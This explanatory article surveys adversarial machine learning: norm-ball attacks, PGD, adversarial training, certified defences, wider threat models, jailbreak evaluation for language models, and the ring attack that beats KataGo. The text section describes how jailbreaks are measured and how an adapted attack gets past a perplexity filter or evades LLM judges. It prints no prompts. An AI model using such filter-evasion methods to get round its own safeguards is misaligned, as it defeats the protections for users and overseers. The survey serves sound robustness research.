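# Adversarial Attacks Outside Norm Balls, and the High-Dimensional Geometry of Adversarial Examples

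## What is a norm-bounded attack, and why did it become the standard?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually without a person noticing the change. In the best-known cases, a pattern too faint to see on a display makes an image classifier with excellent test scores mislabel a photograph. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently: Biggio and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade trained classifiers at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues, who found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the name.

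Most research since then has limited the attacker to inputs within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by a mathematical norm. This limit shaped how researchers attack, train and rank models. It also left open what happens when an attacker ignores the limit, and whether the geometry of high-dimensional spaces puts errors close to almost every input whatever the defender does.

### Measuring a change to an image

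A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. Altering the image moves this point. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered version, the perturbation is δ = *x′* − *x*.

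A norm gives δ a size. The L*p* norms all come from one formula,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

L1 (*p* = 1) adds up the absolute changes. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the largest single change, which is the formula's limit as *p* grows. L0 counts how many entries changed. It isn't strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count the same, but the literature treats it as one.

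Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and change it in two ways:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first pixel by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Raise all four pixels by 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both changes are the same size under L1. The even one is a quarter as large as the other under L-infinity and four times as large under L0. So an attacker with an L-infinity limit spreads tiny changes over the whole picture, while an attacker with an L0 limit changes a few pixels as much as they like.

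The norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε (epsilon) of *x*. For an image of two pixels, the L-infinity ball is a square centred on *x*, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a diamond. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each of the 3,072 values in an image can change by up to 8.

### Finding the worst point in the ball

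A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In the most common one the attacker wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack; a targeted attack aims for a particular label), knows the model's weights, and may submit any valid image in the ball. The attack then becomes an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *y* is the true label, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer.

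The quickest method takes one step. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. If the loss were a straight slope, the best move inside an L-infinity ball would be to push every value by the full ε in its own direction, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does just that. Real loss surfaces curve, so Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), goes like this for L-infinity:

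1. Start at a random point in the ball around *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range, and any value outside the valid brightness range to its limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model now gives a wrong label.

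In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

A pixel value of 100 with a budget of eight intensity levels may range from 92 to 108. If a round pushes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. For L2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, if δ becomes longer than ε, scales it back to length ε.

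This climb may not end at the worst point in the ball, because the surface can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

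### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where *S* is the set of allowed perturbations. At each training step the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the new weights.

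Earlier attempts had trained models on one-step FGSM images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) recounts a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that such a model could learn gradients that led only to easy examples, which weakened the training attack but left the model vulnerable. PGD is much harder to weaken in this way. Training with PGD, Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. They also found that robust models needed far more capacity than ordinary ones.

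But PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Brau and colleagues point out that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the finished model has no robustness guarantee.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence proves that no perturbation within a stated norm ball changes the model's prediction on a given input. One method, formal verification, encodes the network as a system of constraints and passes it to a solver, but solving the problem exactly is NP-complete for common networks and therefore infeasible for networks of useful size. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. A larger majority certifies a larger radius, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and each prediction requires many runs of the model.

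Lipschitz networks are cheaper. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never changes by more than *K* times the change in its input. If the designer builds the network so that *K* is known, the gap between the top two scores gives a safe radius at once. For L2 it is

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

With *K* = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, no perturbation shorter than about 0.71 can change the label. When *K* is unknown, a large gap between the scores doesn't guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary network whose gap of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Beside it they plot a Lipschitz network that certifies a radius of 0.24 on the same kind of image.

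The proof guarantees only that the model's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, so a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout it. The software can also fail when the mathematics is correct. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

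### Why the ball won

In principle, none of this requires a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues allowed *S* to be any set, chose the L-infinity ball as a stand-in for visual similarity, and called for better notions of similarity.

The norm ball became standard largely because it is convenient. Two laboratories that use the same norm and ε agree on exactly which inputs count. An attack can project onto the ball by clipping or rescaling, whereas nobody can write down a projection onto the set of all pictures a person would still call a cat. Lipschitz certificates depend on the ball even more, since they are statements about distance. Evaluation also needs no human judges. If ε is small enough, one can assume that the true label hasn't changed, so a computer can score thousands of attacked images against the dataset's labels, which makes a leaderboard possible.

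The specific values of ε and *p* have less support. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that researchers often pick ε arbitrarily after looking at some attacked images, and default to *p* = 1, 2 or infinity without further study. In their experiments, values of *p* between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between perturbations that change few pixels and perturbations that look smooth. Researchers also dispute whether any such limit describes what real attackers do.

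### The scores in 2025 and 2026

The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after an attack within ε. The *RobustBench* leaderboard computes it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Outsiders can also submit attacks tailored to a defence whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated. Researchers still use this protocol. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) rates its ImageNet models with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at L-infinity 4/255. The protocol has also spread to models that handle both images and text. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.93% robust accuracy on a set of pet photographs under the same L-infinity bound, using two attacks from the AutoAttack family.

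*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the leaderboard's results as of July 2026. The top entry in every category is a version of MeanSparse, a method from Amini et al. (2024) that modifies a model after training. "Clean" accuracy in the table means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Benchmark and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary model |
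|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Attacks at these budgets reduce an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that attacks at L-infinity 4/255 cut the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5 to a score of zero on two question-answering tests. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but it lowers clean accuracy, as the clean columns show, and takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to Brau and colleagues, the scaling law fitted in the same work predicts a ceiling near 90%, and reaching it would take around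 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times more. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024.

Certified scores are lower. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best deterministic results, all under L2, using Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. It certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet it certifies 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1. For any one model, true robustness lies between the two kinds of score. Attacked accuracy can only overstate it, because an attack that fails may have been too weak, and a sound certificate can only understate it.

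How much an attack overstates a model's robustness can depend on easily missed details, such as which software library it comes from. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the smallest successful perturbations that any of them found. One strong attack, an automated version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another.

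Using a single fixed ε also causes problems. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, prefer minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. The results give robust accuracy over the whole range of ε. These accuracy curves can cross for different models, so a claim that one model is more robust than another is incomplete without its ε. When the researchers moved ε away from the leaderboard's value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted at least five places in the L2 ranking.

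### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) separates three definitions of "fooling the model", which differ in what they compare the model's answer with. Here *c*(*x*) is the true label of *x*.

- Prediction change: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The model's answer differs from its answer on the original.
- Corrupted instance: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*). The model's answer differs from the original's true label.
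- Error region: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x′*). The model's answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

Certificates rule out prediction changes. Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, since it scores attacked images against the labels of the originals. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which began the geometric argument about high dimensions, implicitly uses the error-region definition.

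All three coincide when the model classifies the original correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions nearly always hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice among the three hardly matters in practice.

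The choice of definition matters once a perturbation is big enough to change what the input is. Suppose someone redraws a handwritten 3 until it is plainly an 8. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count a model as fooled if it correctly answers "8" and as robust if it still answers "3". Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one that guarantees the model has made a mistake. Oddly, though, a perfect classifier has no error region and therefore no adversarial examples under this definition, no matter how close its inputs lie to the border between two classes.

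## What can an attacker change when no norm limits them?

In research built on the norm ball, the attacker starts from an existing input and alters it. Spammers instead write each message or draw each picture from scratch, and they don't care how far it is from any other input as long as it gets past the filter and someone reads the advertisement.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what attackers of real systems could submit. They used a broad definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They then sorted attackers by action space, the part of a threat model that states which inputs the attacker may submit, asking who picks the starting point and what the finished input still has to achieve.

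| Action space | Starting point | What the input must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random draw from the data | No person can tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random draw from the data | It keeps the content: a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | It looks to a person like a real input |
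| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It delivers some payload: any cat will do, not one particular cat |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | Nothing |

*A*(*x*) is the set of inputs available to an attacker who starts from *x*. For a norm-bounded attacker, *A*(*x*) is the ball around *x*. The attackers in the last three rows have no starting input, so a distance limit cannot apply to them.

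If one action space contains another, the attacker with the larger space can do anything the other can, so a model's true accuracy against the stronger attacker can't be higher than against the weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues used this to check published results and found that some defence papers reported better scores against the stronger of two attackers, a pattern they named "hardness inversion". The likely explanation is that the stronger attack got stuck before it found the errors.

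### Real attackers and their limits

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must preserve its content so that viewers can follow it, but change the video enough to evade automated copy detection. The viewers are on the pirate's side, so the changes can be obvious. For example, pirates crop the picture or re-film a television screen.

The main example of a non-suspicious attack targets a voice assistant. The attacker plays audio that sounds to people in the room like a voicemail or an advertisement but that the device processes as a command, perhaps to buy something. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that the example only works if somebody is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. If nobody is there, the attacker can play any noise.

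Image spam and malware are content-constrained attacks, and both were established businesses long before the well-known adversarial example made by perturbing a photograph of a panda. The spammer's picture has to carry the advertisement. The malware author's program has to run and do its damage, but it doesn't matter what it looks like to a person. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition is limited only by what they can physically hold up to the camera.

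The remaining case, the indistinguishable perturbation, is the closest to the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker would need one, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps, since a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny, but an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can make a bigger one or start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues called their own examples sketches, so their search doesn't prove that no such case exists. Even so, they counted well over fifty defence papers that used the norm-ball rules, many of them citing security as the reason.

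### The knocked-over stop sign

The most common example in those papers was the self-driving car. An attacker makes small changes to a stop sign, the car's vision system misreads it, and the car drives into the junction. Gilmer and colleagues replied with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign. Wind knocks signs over too, so the designers of self-driving cars must already handle a junction where the sign is missing.

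By this argument, a classifier hardened against faint changes would not have stopped this attacker, and the remedy lies largely in the rest of the car. Vision errors may still be harmful. Other popular examples have the same weakness. A forged cheque that only a neural network misreads will fail as soon as a bank teller looks at the image, so the forger would do better to fool the teller as well.

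Gilmer and colleagues then proposed the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs, unchanged, until the model gets one wrong. Norm-ball defences do worse against this attack because they give up some accuracy on unaltered images. Going by the July 2026 leaderboard, an attacker who submits random CIFAR-10 test images would need about 16 tries on average to fool the top L-infinity model, and about 200 to fool the best ordinary one.

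Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with this part in a separate subsection. He argued that, for security, the overall share of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them, and transfer them between models. The one-step attack FGSM produces a set of images with zero volume, yet nearly every image in it fools an undefended model. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a hardened model was the better choice only if norm-bounded attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

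Both points hold, but for different attackers. A high error rate helps people who have no technical skill but can try many times, such as the users who fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs with pictures that included a dachshund in a hot dog costume. An attacker who has the model's weights can use them to find errors directly.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a norm-ball defence against attacks that preserve an image's content. They used the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity limit. Changing only background pixels, which left every digit easy to read, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before an error was six.

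### The case for keeping the norm ball

Defenders of the norm ball mostly concede that real attackers ignore it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but still recommended working on them, because their precise definition allows principled work. They also argued that a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Goodfellow and Mądry were both coauthors, and Goodfellow had also coauthored the 2018 critique within the previous eight months. The two positions are compatible, since he had already described small-perturbation research, in a footnote to the 2018 paper, as basic research that might later matter for security.

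Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) developed the reply further in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They treated robustness in the ball as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and noted that the methods for certifying it carry over to some other changes. For example, a designer can describe a rotation by its angle and bound the angle. They also argued that nobody can define similarity of meaning in a form that a proof could use. A second neural network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could then fool the classifier and the judge together, making any certificate that relied on the judge worthless.

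Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient. By the containment argument above, it is necessary when the attacker can reach every point in the ball, because any failure there is then a failure against that attacker. Someone who uploads an image file can do this by setting every pixel. Robustness in the whole ball may not be necessary against someone with a sticker and a street sign, who can't reach most points in it, or against a malware author, whose program may stop working if a few bytes change. Mangal and colleagues acknowledged the complaint that the norm-bounded attacker is too strong in this respect, since it needs complete control over the model's input.

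A defence that works inside the norm ball is not guaranteed to work outside it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors offered the norm ball as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions optimised the toy problem's score and had not carried over.

### Text: fluency, computation and queries

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. Rando and colleagues explain why the norm ball never became standard for jailbreaks. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has achieved nothing. The norm ball is meant to keep the correct answer fixed. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the input, so the attacker can submit anything.

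In some threat models, attackers can also change the language model itself, by retraining it or deleting parts of it. The same threat model would be pointless in image classification, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

But comparing attacks requires some limit. Some inputs produce harmful text without revealing any weakness, as when a user supplies the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Attacks also differ widely in the resources they need and in how strange they look. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) list the measures in use, including fluency, number of queries to the model, running time and length, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their own threat model sets a minimum fluency and reports the computation each attack uses.

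Their measure of fluency is perplexity, which is high when a text contains unlikely sequences. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. For a window of eight tokens *w*₁ to *w*₈, the perplexity is

$$\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}$$

where *P* is the estimated probability of a token given the one before it. If every token had a one-in-a-hundred chance of following its neighbour, the perplexity would be 100. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text and stops most gibberish.

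They preferred simple counts to a neural network's estimate of fluency partly because an attacker can fool a neural network, the same objection that Mangal and colleagues raised against using a neural network to measure similarity. They also wanted each check to take little computation. Otherwise attacks would be slow, and a model might look robust only because nobody had enough computing power to attack it properly. For the same reason, they report the attacker's total number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on the hardware.

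The filter blocked the strongest existing attack almost entirely. But after the researchers adapted that attack to the filter, it succeeded on an average of 82% of harmful requests across ten small open models, compared with 89% without the filter. So the limit makes attacks comparable but gives little protection by itself.

Unlike a norm ball, a fluency limit restricts what the input looks like without reference to any original. It is a rough stand-in for the constraint that Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious input.

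A limit on queries represents the defender's ability to react. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that if a social media site bans users after their first forbidden upload, it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has unlimited tries. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) include computational effort in the definition of an attacker's capabilities and note that deployed systems may monitor how many requests a user sends.

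### What went missing with the norm

Schwinn and colleagues name two direct losses when attacks leave the norm ball. Researchers no longer have limits that a program can enforce with little computation (norms, or edit distance for discrete data), and different laboratories no longer share a threat model. Both were among the conveniences that made the ball standard.

Researchers also lost a way to check their evaluations. With images, they could remove the limit on ε and confirm that the attack succeeded every time, since an attacker with no limit can swap in a completely different picture. If a defence survived, the evaluation was faulty. This check doesn't work for language models, because the attacker already has no limit and automated attacks often failed anyway. Schwinn and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, breaking these models still took considerable manual effort. So when an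 automated attack fails, researchers can't tell whether the model is strong or the attack is weak.

Without a norm limit, researchers also can't check automatically whether an attack succeeded, because that check relied on nearby images sharing a label. They now have to judge whether a model's answer is harmful, and they mostly use another language model to do it. Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly better than random guessing. Rando and colleagues add that a defence built on a filter resembling the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses.

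Both groups want to regain precision by working on smaller problems, at least some of the time. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives one hidden input. A successful attack is then certain to exist, so a method that fails to find one must be weak, and researchers can use the old check again. Rando and colleagues argue that a field that can't solve carefully scoped problems is unlikely to solve vague ones, though they think demonstrations on vague problems are worthwhile when the potential harm is clear.

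Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the concern that the history of the norm ball will repeat itself. They note that image defences that did well against norm-bounded attacks failed against simple colour changes, and that people have found ways past language models' safeguards that automated attacks missed, sometimes just by rewording a request. Results on a small problem can show how good a search method is, but not whether a deployed system is safe.

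### Go: an attacker bound only by the rules

Board games offer a precise threat model without a norm. The attacker may make any legal move and succeeds by winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with a larger search, measured in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

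The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. A stronger player would also beat KataGo, so the researchers looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to people KataGo would easily defeat. Their adversaries lost to human amateurs.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

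"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a second adversary, trained against a patched version of KataGo with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo's network typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

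A Go expert among the authors learned the method from the game records and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of KataGo's training games against itself from ring positions. The original adversary then almost never won, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against each of three defences: KataGo's continued training on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes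 the board differently from KataGo's.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some adversarial training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some adversarial training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more adversarial training | 65,536 | 56% |
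| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries with different training budgets, so they rank the defences only roughly. All of these adversaries used a version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attack exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

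Because there was no ε to report, Tseng and colleagues proposed three other measures of a Go program's robustness. A program has human robustness if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. Its training-compute robustness is high if training an adversary to beat it takes a lot of computation, and its inference-compute robustness is high if extra search efficiently overcomes its weaknesses. None of the three defended programs had human robustness. The defences did increase the computation an attacker needed, but the final adversary against the nine-round program still needed only 26% of the computation spent on training that program.

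In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the defence study, KataGo's developer gave an explanation for why fixes for one ring don't carry over to others. Ring-shaped groups vary in size, in the space inside them, in the condition of the groups around them and in many other ways, so there are an enormous number of distinct situations. They are also rare when the program plays itself, so its training includes too few of them to learn from. An adversary finds and exploits one or two of the flaws, and the many others stay undiscovered and unfixed.

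Tseng and colleagues' experiments fit this account. After nine rounds, the defended program beat every adversary it had trained against but still lost to new variants that people find no harder to handle. Training against any fixed adversary took little computation. The bottleneck was finding new adversaries, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster and more varied attack methods might eventually supply enough examples for the program to withstand new variants too.

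## How do attacks that move or recolour pixels work?

An attacker can rotate, bend or tint an existing image, or move brightness between its pixels, instead of adding a separate number to each pixel. The altered image is *x′* = *T*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the original image, *T* is a transformation such as a rotation, and *w* is its settings, such as an angle. The attacker searches for the settings that raise the model's loss the most. The search method has turned out to matter as much as the limit on the settings.

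### A one-pixel shift

Suppose a CIFAR-sized image has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating white (1) and black (0) and starting with white. Sliding the image one pixel to the right, with a black column entering at the left edge, turns every white pixel black and every black pixel white.

| Measure | Distance to the shifted copy | Distance to a blank mid-grey image | Usual CIFAR-10 budget |
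|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| L2 | 55.4 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 3,072 | 1,536 | none standard |
| L0 | 3,072 | 3,072 | none standard |

Under each of these measures, the two images are as far apart as valid images of this size can be, yet a person sees the same stripes in both. Under three of the four, erasing the stripes changes the image less than sliding them does.

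Photographs have smoother areas, so the distances are less extreme, but they are still large. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that moving MNIST digits by 5% of the image's width, about 1.4 pixels, changes them by an average L2 distance of 5.2. That is more than three times the radius of 1.58 that certifiers have used on the same digits.

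### Turning and sliding the whole image

Fawzi and Frossard noticed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts could fool neural networks. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, then studied how best to search for the harmful ones. Their attacker chooses three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), the pixel at (*u*, *v*) moves to

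$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The angle could be up to 30 degrees either way. Each shift could be up to about 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers filled the uncovered corners with black. They compared three ways of searching:

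- **Gradient:** start from random settings and take 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, as PGD does, but over the three settings rather than the pixels.
- **Worst of 10:** try ten random settings and keep the most damaging.
- **Grid:** try every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all.

Only the gradient search needs the model's weights. This is how accurate ordinary models remained:

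| Dataset | Unaltered | One random transformation | Gradient | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. Trying ten random transformations lowered it far more, and the grid search lowered it further still. Rotations and shifts also reinforced each other. On MNIST, the grid search left accuracy at 90% with shifts alone and 71% with rotations alone.

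Models fail on rotated or shifted pictures even when no edges are lost. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new models on the padded images. The grid of rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient fails and the grid succeeds

Mądry and colleagues found that the loss peaks inside an L-infinity ball were nearly equal in height, so it hardly mattered which one an attacker reached. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against rotation angle and shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. The angles that fool a classifier on a given photograph lie in scattered bands, with harmless angles between them.

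They suspected that having so few settings makes the uneven surface harder to search. A search stuck on a low peak has far fewer ways off it when it can move in only three directions than it would in a 3,072-dimensional space.

The small number of settings also makes a grid search practical, whereas trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷² attempts. The grid still only samples the possible rotations and shifts. Its angles are 2 degrees apart and its shifts on CIFAR-10 are 1.5 pixels apart, so the true worst-case accuracy could be lower than the table shows.

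### Defences against rotation and translation

Engstrom and colleagues tried several ways to train models that withstand the grid.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training in an L-infinity ball | 1.2% | 6.0% | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 at each training step | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
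| Worst of 10, plus voting | 98% | 82% | 56% |

L-infinity training barely improved robustness to rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on MNIST, mostly by making the model more sensitive to shifts. Under a grid search over shifts alone, the L-infinity-trained MNIST model had 34% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. When an attack combined L-infinity noise with rotations and shifts, the loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone.

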